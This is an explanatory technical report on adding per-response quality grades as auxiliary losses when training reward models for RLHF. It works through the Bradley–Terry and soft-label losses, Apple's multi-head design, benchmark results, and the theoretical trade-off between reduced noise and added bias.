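# Per-response quality ratings as auxiliary regularisers in reward modelling, and their effect on preference accuracy

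## Reward models, comparisons and grades

A reward model is a language model altered to produce a number instead of text. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs a reward, which should reflect how good people would find the response. Developers train reward models mostly on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Many annotation projects also collect grades, which score each response by itself on a named quality, such as following the instruction, telling the truth or avoiding harm. Some developers add the error in predicting those grades to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They hope that learning to predict grades will also make the model better at predicting preferences. This extra loss term is called an auxiliary regulariser. It is hard to establish whether it works, because several explanations can fit the same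 improvement.

### What the reward is for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes more responses during training than people could read, so a reward model scores them instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote demonstration answers, on which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. Finally, an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model (the "policy") so that its responses earned higher rewards. A penalty for diverging from the starting model guarded against over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. Developers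 also use reward models to pick the best of several finished responses (best-of-N sampling) and to filter training data.

A language model turns text into vectors, and a final "unembedding" layer turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token (word-piece). To get a reward instead, OpenAI removed that layer and had the network output a single value. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes the usual method, which passes the vector h at the last token of the response through one linear layer. The reward is w·h + b, where w and b are learned. This layer, called the preference head, is tiny, and nearly all the model's parameters are in the network that produces h. If developers add more heads that read the same vector, h becomes a shared embedding, and training any one head can change the embedding the others receive.

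### From a comparison to a loss

A comparison gives no target value for either reward. It gives only an order, so the loss has to turn two rewards into a probability that one response beats the other. The standard way is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets its chance of winning to its share of the two strengths. With strengths written as exp(r), where r is the reward, the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

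P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward difference is therefore the log odds of winning. Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability:

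loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 in favour of the preferred response gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly dominate the updates. Because the slope of the loss never quite reaches zero, training can still lower the loss on a memorised pair by widening the gap, even if the annotator's choice was random or a mistake.

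Adding the same constant c to both rewards doesn't change the loss, since (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. The constant can differ between prompts, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own. OpenAI had to set a zero point by shifting the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0 before reinforcement learning began. Grades are on a fixed scale and can't be shifted this way, so they can include offsets shared by all responses to a prompt, which don't help rank those responses.

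### What a grade adds to a comparison

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and why Paris built it. Response A is a full paragraph on the 1889 World's Fair, the engineers and the public protests, but it falsely claims that the tower remained the world's tallest structure until 1950. Response B is one sentence, which correctly says that the tower opened in 1889 for the World's Fair.

If an annotator prefers response B to response A, and B is both shorter and more accurate, the comparison records the preference but doesn't show which difference led to it. The model can learn whether annotators reward brevity or accuracy only from many other pairs, in which the shorter response is not always the more accurate one. Grades show directly that A's fault is its inaccuracy. On a five-point scale, A might get 5 for instruction following, 2 for truthfulness and 5 for harmlessness, while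 B gets 4, 5 and 5.

The comparison still reflects how the annotator weighed a false sentence against a richer answer, which the grades do not show. Deriving a preference from the grades alone requires supplying that weighting, which can change while the grades stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A might well win under the first instruction, but B should win under the second.

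The same labellers also graded single responses. They rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether the response made things up and whether it met a constraint in the instruction. OpenAI used these grades to evaluate finished models, but its reward-model loss uses only comparisons. This report examines adding such grades to the loss, as Apple does with what it calls single-sided gradings.

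### Preference accuracy

Preference accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward. Guessing scores 50%. Because test sets are finite, an accuracy p measured on n comparisons has a standard error of sqrt(p(1−p)/n). At 64% on 1,000 comparisons, that is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true value could easily lie between 61% and 67%. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take more than 9,000 comparisons.

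Testing two models on the same comparisons makes the difference in their accuracy less noisy, because only pairs that exactly one model gets right affect it. If there are 100 such pairs among 1,000, the difference has a standard error of about 1 point. A 2-point gain, where one model is right on 60 of those pairs and the other on 40, is then about as large as chance would plausibly produce. It is worth checking gains of a point or two from an extra loss term this way before trying to explain them.

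An accuracy between 60% and 70% need not mean a poor reward model, because annotators disagree. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each test label comes from one labeller, a model can do no better than always predict the majority view. Its accuracy would then be between 73%, if all the disagreement is on pairs where labellers split evenly, and 84%, if the disagreement is spread equally over all pairs. The company's reward models reached 72.4% on labellers whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% on labellers they had not seen.

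### RewardBench and its successors

Disagreement of this sort was one motive for RewardBench, the first widely used public test of reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, note that the older preference test sets top out at 60 to 70% for this reason. They built pairs in which one response is better on grounds that a person can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The benchmark has 2,985 pairs in four categories:

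| Category | Pairs | Typical contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A clearly good answer against a weak one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer to the question asked against a polished answer that misses it |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against harmful text or, where a harmless prompt merely sounds alarming, an answer against a refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code against buggy code, or a correct solution in mathematics against a wrong one |

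The overall score averages the category accuracies instead of pooling the pairs, so the 358 Chat pairs count as much as the 1,431 Reasoning pairs. The original leaderboard also included a fifth group, the older test sets, at half weight. Scores on small categories are noisy; an accuracy of 75% on Chat Hard has a standard error of 2 points.

Models soon did well on RewardBench. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on graded responses, led the 2024 leaderboard with 89.0. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most prompts have one right response among four, so chance accuracy falls to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and ArmoRM gets 66.5.

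Among the other successors, RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts by the count in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). It includes chat items whose rejected response is the good one with factual errors added, much like response A above. JudgeBench focuses on correctness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) presents PPE, which covers 18,593 prompts and includes a large set of human preferences.

Reward models now score high on the tests with checkable answers. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the best model with a scalar output, at 84.1 on RewardBench 2, 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench. The paper's own system, a 27-billion-parameter language model that uses rubrics and checking tools before giving a judgement, scores 85.0, 91.5 and 82.1 on the same tests. Human preferences remain much harder to predict. In the comparison compiled in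 *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), most scalar models score between 59% and 64% on the human-preference portion of PPE, and the best scores 70.6%.

Precise instruction following, a quality annotators commonly grade, is another weakness. The Skywork model scores 66.3% on that domain of RewardBench 2, compared with 98.4% on staying on topic. On IF-RewardBench, which tests ranking responses by how well they follow instructions, Chen and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.13 for the Skywork model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A general-purpose model of 27 billion parameters, simply prompted to judge, scored 0.41.

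How well these scores predict practical results depends on how the reward model is used. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results in best-of-N sampling. With PPO the relationship was weaker. Models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, and some top scorers did badly because their training had started from a different checkpoint than the policy's. A reward model built on Llama Instruct served a Tulu policy poorly, although both descend from the same Llama base model. For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports a negative correlation between the scores of top models and the quality of the policies trained on them. Gains in preference accuracy are therefore useful but don't guarantee a better assistant.

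### Added labels and added constraint

In machine learning, a regulariser is anything that keeps a model from fitting the accidents of its training data. Most regularisers use no new labels. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which favours small weights whatever the data contain. Label smoothing replaces the target "A wins with probability 1" by 1 − ε, with the same small ε for every pair. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show what this does to the Bradley–Terry loss. Write Δ for the reward gap. The smoothed loss is −(1−ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ), and since log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ, it simplifies to

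−log σ(Δ) + εΔ.

Label smoothing adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, proportional to the gap between the preferred response's score and the rejected one's. With ε at 0.1, the value they used, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, and widening the gap further raises it. The penalty makes the model less confident but adds no new information about the responses. A soft label has a similar formula, but its target depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the response, which is new information about the pair.

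Regularisation alone, without quality ratings, can raise or lower a reward model's accuracy by a few percentage points. In the *GRAM* experiments, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 74.1% on RewardBench. Freezing part of the network raised the average to 74.9%, and adding a loss term for generating text raised it to 77.4%. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the same two measures lowered the average from 72.8% to 70.5% and 71.2% respectively. Reorganising the data is sometimes enough to prevent overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all comparisons together, but not when they kept the comparisons from each prompt in one batch. Overfitting is also not always the main limit on accuracy. Eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had gone through their data twice, although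 the common advice is to stop after one pass.

The term "auxiliary regulariser" describes only part of what grades do. The extra loss term constrains the shared embedding, which must support the grade predictions as well as the reward, but it also adds labels that the comparisons do not contain. With three grades for each of two responses, a single binary choice is accompanied by six numbers, which someone had to read the responses to assign. If accuracy then rises, the cause may be the constraint, the added information, or both.

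If a reward model trained with grades beats a plain Bradley–Terry model, the grades helped, but the gain could come from their content or only from the regularising effect of an extra task. To show that the content matters, the model would also have to beat a well-tuned regulariser that uses no new labels, or the same loss term with the grades shuffled among responses. Shuffling keeps the extra task but makes the grades uninformative about the responses. Since annotators' time is limited, a developer would also want to know whether spending the same hours on more comparisons, or using the same grades outside the loss, would have improved accuracy more.

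## How grades are added to the training loss

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2024) describes a reward-model loss that uses grades, in enough detail to recompute it by hand. The reward model helped to train two language models, one with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. Its loss modifies the plain Bradley–Terry loss by using soft labels for the comparisons and adding a second term based on the grades.

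### What the annotators record

For each prompt, Apple's annotators read two responses, choose the better one and mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. They also grade each response by itself on four qualities. They grade instruction following, truthfulness and harmlessness as "major issue", "minor issue" or "no issue", and verbosity as "too verbose", "too short" or "just right". Each record therefore contains a prompt, a chosen response, a rejected response, a preference level and eight grades.

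In this format, the two answers about the Eiffel Tower might get the following labels.

| | Response A (a paragraph with a false claim) | Response B (one correct sentence) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Rejected | Chosen, "better" |
| Instruction following | No issue | Minor issue |
| Verbosity | Just right | Too short |
| Truthfulness | Major issue | No issue |
| Harmlessness | No issue | No issue |

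Two of the grades favour A, although the annotator chose B. The harmlessness grades are equal, so they don't help rank the pair, but they still add two terms to the loss.

Apple uses the grading questions to guide the comparison, then keeps the answers as training labels. The grades are therefore not independent of the preference label. An annotator who misses the false claim about the tower's height will probably mark A "no issue" for truthfulness and may well prefer A too, making both labels wrong for the same reason.

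The responses come from a changing set of Apple's newest and best models, which Apple calls a model committee. After each batch of annotation, Apple updates the reward model, trains new policies and samples the next batch of responses from them. The grades therefore cover responses similar to those the reward model will score next.

### One embedding, five heads

Apple's reward model is a transformer that takes the prompt and the response together as input. The shared embedding h is the last layer's vector at the final non-padding token. (*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) instead describes a reward model that pools the final vectors into one embedding.) Five heads take h as input. The preference head is the usual linear layer, with weights w. The four grade heads, one for each quality, are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks with at least one nonlinear layer. Each MLP outputs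 one score for each of the three possible grades, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Apple uses only the preference head's output during reinforcement learning. The grade heads affect only the reward model's training, so Apple could delete them afterwards without changing any rewards. The method therefore adds annotation work but no extra computation when the reward model is in use.

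For its next generation of models, Apple (2025) again combined a preference loss with single-sided gradings as regularisation, this time on images as well as text. It also trained a second reward model with extra heads, but used it only to select prompts.

### Preference levels as soft labels

Apple assigns each preference level a target probability p, from 0.95 for "significantly better" down to 0.65 for "negligibly better". If Δ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, the ranking loss is

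L_rank = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

Setting p to 1 gives back the plain Bradley–Terry loss. As with label smoothing, the loss simplifies to

L_rank = −log σ(Δ) + (1 − p)Δ.

Apple's loss is therefore label smoothing with a different strength for each preference level. Its slope with respect to the gap Δ is σ(Δ) − p, where σ(Δ) is the predicted probability and p is the target. The slope is zero at Δ = log(p / (1 − p)), and the loss rises if the gap grows beyond that.

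| Preference level | Target p | Gap with the lowest loss | Loss at that gap | Slope at equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.199 | −0.45 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.423 | −0.35 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.562 | −0.25 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.647 | −0.15 |

When the two responses have equal rewards, the loss is 0.693 for every preference level. For a "negligibly better" pair, the loss can fall by only 0.05 from there, and its initial slope is a third of that for a "significantly better" pair. Comparisons that the annotator found close, which are also the most likely to be wrong, therefore influence the model less.

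To train Llama 2's reward models, Meta instead subtracted a margin m from the gap Δ, with a larger m for stronger preferences. The loss is −log σ(Δ − m), and its slope never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the gap indefinitely. At a gap of 1.73, where Apple's loss for "better" is flat, a margin loss with m = 1 still has a slope of −0.32. Apple found that soft labels worked better than margins.

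The targets can be read as the chance that another annotator would make the same choice. Apple reported in 2025 that graders' preferences differ on about 20 to 30% of its preference data, mostly where the prompt is subjective, difficult or obscure. If that figure describes pairs of graders, the average target should be between 0.70 and 0.80, which is within the range Apple chose a year earlier but near its lower end.

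Soft labels can also change which response the model scores higher. Suppose 60% of annotators find response A negligibly better and 40% find response B significantly better. The average target probability for A is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.41, so the best-fitting model gives B the higher reward. With plain labels the target would be 0.60, and A would get the higher reward. Ranking B first may be the better judgement, since the minority feels more strongly, but it lowers preference accuracy, which counts only which response each annotator chose. When all annotators express the same strength of preference, soft labels shrink the gap in reward without reversing it.

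### The grade loss and the total

For each grade, Apple uses the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the grade head gave to the annotator's grade. With four qualities and two responses, eight of these terms make up the grade loss:

L_grade = sum over the 4 qualities and 2 responses of −log(probability of the annotator's grade).

The complete loss is

L = L_rank + λ L_grade.

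Suppose the annotator marked B as "better" than A, and the model gives B a reward of 1.2 and A a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) = 0.690, so the model gives B a 69% chance of winning, against a target of 85%. The ranking loss is

−0.85 × log(0.690) − 0.15 × log(0.310) = 0.315 + 0.176 = 0.491.

Widening the gap to 1.73 would bring it down to its minimum of 0.423. If every grade head gives the annotator's grade a probability of 0.7, each of the eight terms is −log(0.7) = 0.357, and the grade loss is 2.85. With λ at 0.1, the total is

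0.491 + 0.1 × 2.85 = 0.776.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Apple gives its four target probabilities in the appendix that defines the loss, but no value for λ. The grades would make up 5% of this pair's total loss with λ at 0.01, and 85% with λ at 1.

Because Apple sums the eight terms instead of averaging them, λ isn't directly comparable to the weight in another developer's loss. A weight of 0.1 on the sum equals a weight of 0.8 on the average. Adding a fifth quality would also raise the grades' share of the loss unless the developer lowered λ.

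A grade head can reach a low loss without using anything in the response. If 95% of responses have no harmlessness issue and the other 5% have a minor one, a head that outputs those two percentages for every response has an average loss of 0.199, compared with 1.099 for assigning equal probability to each of the three grades. A developer can check whether a head has learned to grade responses by comparing its loss with that of always predicting the overall grade frequencies.

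### How the grade loss affects the reward

Training changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to it. For the preference head's weights, the slope is

(σ(Δ) − p)(h_chosen − h_rejected).

Neither λ nor any grade appears in this expression, so the grade loss does not act on w directly. It can affect the reward only by updating the shared network's parameters, which changes the embeddings. In the worked pair, σ(Δ) − p is 0.690 − 0.85 = −0.16, so a training step moves w towards the chosen response's embedding and away from the rejected one's.

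If a developer froze that network and trained only the heads, the grades would have no effect on the reward, whatever the value of λ, with one indirect exception. Some training set-ups shrink all updates when the overall gradient is too large, and the grade loss contributes to that gradient. Freezing the network is therefore a useful check on an implementation. If the rewards still depend noticeably on the grades, the grades are reaching the preference head in some unintended way.

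For the chosen response's embedding, the slope has two parts:

(σ(Δ) − p)w + λ × (the sum of the four grade heads' slopes).

The first part, from the comparison, always lies along w, so it can only push B's embedding in the direction that raises B's reward, whatever the annotator's reason for choosing B. The grade heads also push the embedding in other directions, depending on whether the response was graded as truthful, too short or harmful.

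Apple added the gradings to help the model learn a better embedding for capturing human preferences. The Eiffel Tower example shows how this could happen. Suppose the embedding represents how short a response is, but not whether it is accurate. Training on the first pair, in which the shorter response wins, increases the weight on brevity. Training on a second pair, in which a longer and more accurate response wins, reduces that weight by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from the two comparisons.

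Now suppose training on the truthfulness grades has added a second coordinate to the embedding, for accuracy. The difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings is (1, 1) in the first pair, where B is shorter and more accurate, and (−1, 1) in the second. If both pairs have the target 0.85 and the preference head starts with zero weights, the two updates are proportional to 0.35 × (1, 1) and 0.35 × (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 0.7), so the weight on brevity stays at zero and the weight on accuracy increases.

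In this example, the grades only make accuracy available to the preference head, and the comparisons determine how much weight accuracy gets. Training on the first pair alone would have given brevity as much weight as accuracy. Apple's loss doesn't require a truthful response to score higher. If annotators consistently preferred fluent falsehoods, the preference head could use the accuracy coordinate to lower the reward of true answers.

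The grade loss can also change rewards immediately. When a training step moves an embedding to improve a grade prediction, the reward changes by the dot product of w and that movement. Unless the movement is at right angles to w, the reward immediately rises or falls, even when that makes the model fit the comparison less well. If the embeddings of both responses move by the same amount in the same direction, their rewards change equally and the gap between them does not change.

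The grades could also have almost no effect. A large language model may already represent whether a response is short or harmful before reward training begins, in which case the MLP heads can learn to extract those features while the embedding hardly changes. An MLP can also extract information that is encoded nonlinearly in the embedding, which the linear preference head can't do. Apple's grade loss could therefore become small without the embedding representing the grades in a form the preference head can use. Linear grade heads would constrain the embedding more, because each grade would have to be readable along a fixed direction. Apple doesn't explain why it chose MLPs.

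Losses that don't use grades can also affect the reward model through the shared network. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* cites a 2021 finding by Askell and colleagues that reward models transferred better to new data when their training included a loss for generating the preferred response. That loss also keeps the network from specialising entirely in the comparisons. Apple says that the grade terms improved its reward model's accuracy, but part of the gain could have come from this reduced specialisation rather than from the information in the grades.

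### Classes or numbers

Apple treats each grade as one of three separate classes. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead use linear heads to predict each grade as a number, and minimise the squared error.

Separate classes suit verbosity well because they avoid the problems of coding the grades as numbers. If a developer coded "too short", "just right" and "too verbose" as −1, 0 and 1, the numbers would measure length, with the best responses in the middle. A linear preference head can reward higher or lower values of a feature, but not middle values. Coding both faults as 0 and "just right" as 1 would fix this but lose the distinction between the faults.

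For truthfulness, instruction following and harmlessness, treating the grades as separate classes ignores their order, in which "minor issue" lies between "major issue" and "no issue". Suppose the correct grade is "no issue", and two models both give it a probability of 0.7. The first gives the remaining 0.3 to "minor issue", and the second to "major issue". The cross-entropy is 0.357 for both, although the second model's mistake is worse. If the grades are coded as 0, 1 and 2 from worst to best, the first model predicts 1.7 on average and the second 1.4, so the second has the larger squared error, 0.36 compared with 0.09.

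But squared error treats the step from no issue to a minor issue as equal to the step from a minor issue to a major one. A developer can keep the order of the grades without that assumption by training the model to make two yes-or-no predictions, whether there is any issue and whether there is a major issue. In the example, the combined cross-entropy would be 0.357 for the first model and 0.713 for the second.

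Apple's grade labels are also hard, unlike its preference labels. The cross-entropy keeps falling as a head's probability for the annotator's grade approaches 1, even if another annotator would have graded differently. Once a "better" pair reaches a gap of 1.73, its comparison no longer moves the parameters, but its eight grades still do. The grades can therefore have more influence late in training than at the start, and the network can memorise individual annotators' grades. Softening the grade labels would limit this.

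### Separate heads or a term on the reward

A developer could also omit the grade heads and apply the grade loss to the reward itself, for example by penalising the squared difference between the reward and the response's average grade. The grades would then train w directly and give the reward a fixed zero point, which is useful for discarding all responses below a threshold.

The disadvantage appears when the comparison and the grades disagree. On the five-point scale used earlier, response A's grades average 4.0 and B's average 4.67, but an annotator who puts helpfulness first might still prefer A. Matching the rewards to the average grades would put A's reward 0.67 below B's and give the annotator's choice a probability of only 34%. The two losses can't both reach their minimum, and λ determines the compromise. Separate heads avoid the conflict because one head can correctly predict that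 A is less truthful while the preference head gives A the higher reward.

A term on the reward therefore assumes how much each quality matters, and averaging the grades assumes they all matter equally. A developer may want to set the weight of a quality that should override annotators' preferences. But doing so could make the model worse at predicting those preferences, since annotators often don't choose responses by their average grade.

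Another option is to keep separate heads but train them on comparisons. Zhang and colleagues describe ODIN, a reward model with one head for quality and one for length, both trained with a Bradley–Terry loss. Grades can provide such comparisons. If B has a better truthfulness grade than A, then B wins on truthfulness. This removes any offset shared by the two responses, such as an annotator's general strictness. But three-valued grades often tie, as the harmlessness grades do in the example, and a tie between two harmless responses looks the same as a tie between two with a major issue, a difference that Apple's loss does use.

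### Which responses to grade

Apple grades the same responses that its annotators compare. The loss doesn't require this, because each grade term involves only one response. Zhang and colleagues write their loss as a sum over two datasets, one of comparisons and one of graded responses, which may have no prompts in common.

An annotator who has read a response closely enough to compare it can grade it with little extra effort, so using the same responses for both tasks saves reading time. But the annotator's mistakes then affect both the comparison and the grade, as with the false claim about the tower. Separate graders would make their own mistakes, though they would have to read every response again.

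If the grades and comparisons come from separate datasets, a developer can add public grades to private comparisons, or combine a small, carefully graded set with a much larger set of preferences. However, the graded responses may come from weaker models, or the graders may have a different idea of what counts as a minor issue. The grade heads would learn those standards, and the features useful for predicting the grades might not be the ones that decide the comparisons. Developers can also grade just one quality, as Meta did when it added a safety term to the loss for Llama 2.

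### The size of λ

When λ is zero, the grades have no effect and the model is trained on comparisons alone. As λ grows, training increasingly optimises the shared network for predicting the grades, and the preference head must use the resulting embedding. If grades help at all, the best value of λ is between these extremes and depends on the data. Grades add more when there are few comparisons, because millions of comparisons may teach the network the same features without them.

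A term's share of the total loss is a poor guide to its influence on training, because weight updates depend on gradients. In the worked pair, the gradient of the ranking loss with respect to the chosen response's reward is −0.16. The gradient of a grade term with respect to the score for the correct grade is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, or −0.03 after multiplying by a λ of 0.1. The effect of each gradient on the shared embedding also depends on the size of the head's weights, which change during training. Measuring both losses' gradients at the embedding would therefore show the balance more directly than comparing 0.491 with 0.285.

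Zhang and colleagues add their two losses without a weight λ, but the grading scale still affects how much the squared error counts. Doubling every grade, so that a scale from 0 to 4 runs from 0 to 8, quadruples the error for equally good predictions, which has the same effect as quadrupling λ.

Training with some extra losses is sensitive to the weight they are given. Zhang and colleagues report that GRM, a reward model with an added text-generation loss, trained unstably and depended heavily on the balance between the two objectives. They attribute this to a conflict between generating text and scoring it. Predicting grades is more like predicting preferences than generating text is, so the conflict should be milder, but it could still arise where annotators' choices depend on something other than the graded qualities.

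The natural criterion for choosing λ is preference accuracy on held-out comparisons. Total loss is unsuitable because lowering λ reduces it without improving any prediction. But picking the value with the highest measured accuracy can overstate the gain. If λ has no real effect and each measured gain over the plain model has a standard error of 1 point, the best of five values will still appear to improve accuracy by about 1.2 points on average, assuming the five results vary independently. The developer therefore needs one set of comparisons for choosing λ and another for measuring the gain, and should try the same number of settings for any competing regulariser.

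## What theory says about accuracy

In theory, grades can reduce noise because a pair of grades gives some idea of how far apart two responses are, whereas a comparison records only which one won. But grades can also add bias, because the qualities annotators grade may differ from the ones that determine their preferences. A simple calculation for one pair of responses shows how the reduction in noise trades off against the added bias.

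### Noise and bias in a single pair

Suppose n annotators compare the same two responses, and A wins a share p̂ of the time. The Bradley–Terry estimate of the reward gap is log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)). The share itself has variance p(1 − p)/n, and converting it to log odds multiplies that by 1/(p(1 − p))², so the estimated gap has a variance of about

1 / (n·p(1 − p)).

Now suppose n annotators instead grade both responses on the same scale as the reward, and each grade has an independent error with variance s². The difference between an annotator's two grades has variance 2s², and the average of the n differences has variance 2s²/n.

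At p = 0.75, where the true gap is 1.10, the comparisons give a variance of 5.33/n. The grades give the same variance when s² is 2.67, a standard deviation of 1.63. A graded pair can therefore be as informative as a comparison even when the typical error in a grade is larger than the gap. The threshold for s² is 2 for evenly matched responses and 10.5 at p = 0.95, where nearly every comparison has the same result and so gives little information about the size of the gap.

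If annotators privately scored both responses and then chose the one with the higher score, grades would be well within these limits. This process gives the Bradley–Terry model if the scores have independent, Gumbel-distributed errors with variance π²/6, or about 1.64. Recording both scores instead of only the winner would then reduce the variance of the estimated quality difference by 38% at p = 0.75.

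But people don't seem to compare things by scoring them first. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some workers gave numerical answers and others compared pairs. On all seven tasks, comparisons derived from the numbers had more errors than direct comparisons. For distances between cities, the error rate was 46% for the derived comparisons and 17% for the direct ones. The tasks most like grading responses were rating advertising taglines and search results. These have no correct answers, so the researchers measured disagreement instead, which was 31% for scores and 29% for comparisons on the taglines, and 27% and 22% on the search results. Scoring also took between 1.4 and 3.6 times as long.

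A developer therefore has to measure s² before assuming that grades are more informative than comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, under a similar model, the better method depends on the two noise levels and the range of the scores, but not on the number of labels or items. Its bounds are too loose to settle a practical case, because the upper bound on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower bound.

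Those results assume that grades and comparisons measure the same quantity. If the average difference in grades is instead Δ + b, where b is a bias, the expected squared error of the grades is 2s²/n + b², and b² doesn't shrink however many grades the developer collects. The table uses p = 0.75, s² = 1 and b = 0.5, and assumes that the errors in the two kinds of label are independent.

| Labels of each kind (n) | Comparisons only | Grades only | Equal mix | Best mix | Weight on grades in the best mix |
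|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.533 | 0.450 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.270 | 0.081 | 0.045 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.252 | 0.064 | 0.005 | 2% |

With ten labels of each kind, the biased grades have a lower error than the comparisons, and combining them halves the error. With a thousand of each, an equal mix has twelve times the error of the comparisons alone, and even the best mix improves on them by only 2%. A value of λ tuned on a small dataset could therefore be much too high for a large one.

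Any error in the estimated gap adds to squared error, but it affects preference accuracy only if it changes the gap's sign. A bias of −0.5 leaves A ahead, but a bias below −1.10 puts B ahead, and collecting more grades then makes the wrong ranking more certain.

The calculation applies most directly when the grades train the reward itself. When separate heads predict the grades, the bias matters only if training them shifts the shared embedding away from the features that determine preferences.

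### A proof that joint training helps

Zhang and colleagues give the most direct theoretical argument for joint training. Their model, SMORM, has a linear preference head and a linear grade head on one embedding, and they claim to prove that training the heads together makes both more accurate. They first connect errors in individual scores to errors in predicted preferences, then show that extra labels reduce the score errors.

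Let e_A and e_B be the errors in the rewards of two responses. The predicted gap is off by e_A − e_B. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the predicted preference probability is off by at most a quarter of that amount. Writing MSE for the mean squared error of a single reward, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average error in the probability is at most

¼ √(2·MSE).

The published bound holds if the two errors are uncorrelated, but not in general. The mean square of e_A − e_B is 2·MSE minus twice the average product of the errors. It can reach 4·MSE if the errors tend to have opposite signs, so the safe bound is ¼ · 2√MSE. Suppose A's true reward is 0.5 above B's, but the model scores A 0.5 too low and B 0.5 too high. The MSE is 0.25, so the published bound is 0.177. The predicted probability that A wins is 0.378 instead of 0.622, an error of 0.245, which is above the published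 bound and just below the safe one of 0.25. The correction changes only a constant, so a lower MSE still tightens the bound.

A larger problem is that the MSE can be high even when the ranking is perfect. If the rewards for both responses are too high by 3, the errors cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. Comparisons don't determine this shared offset, so training a preference head on them doesn't push it toward a low MSE. The bound also concerns probabilities, and the closer the pair, the smaller the probability error needed to reverse its order.

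The second part of the argument uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels determines a model's parameters. Information from independent labels adds up. With enough data, the variance of the estimated parameters is roughly the inverse of the total information, so adding grades to comparisons can't increase the variance and normally reduces it. Zhang and colleagues treat the bias as approximately zero and the label noise as unchanged, so the MSE falls with the variance.

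The theorem compares a model trained on both comparisons and grades with one trained on comparisons alone. In the single-pair example, a comparison at p = 0.75 and a graded pair with s² = 2.67 each contribute information of 0.1875 about the gap, so adding either one to a first comparison halves the variance. The theorem therefore supports the claim that accurate extra labels help. It doesn't show that grades are better than other labels that cost as much, or that an auxiliary loss is the best way to use grades.

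The theoretical result depends mainly on the zero-bias assumption, which requires one setting of the shared network to be right for preferences and for every grade. If the network has to compromise between them, joint training can reduce the variance and still increase the total error, as in the table above. The theory also assumes enough data for the parameter estimates to settle near their true values. Zhang and colleagues were far from that situation, since they trained networks of two billion parameters or more on at most 400,000 comparisons. The higher accuracy they measured is experimental evidence and doesn't verify the proof.

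The derivation also has gaps. Zhang and colleagues allow the errors in grades and preferences to be correlated, but then add up the information as though the errors were independent. Averaging two labels with equal variance halves the variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only a quarter if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. This matters for Apple's data, where an annotator who misses a false claim gets both the grade and the comparison wrong. The calculation also covers the shared network's parameters but not the grade heads' weights, which must be learned from the same grades and so leave less information for the shared network.

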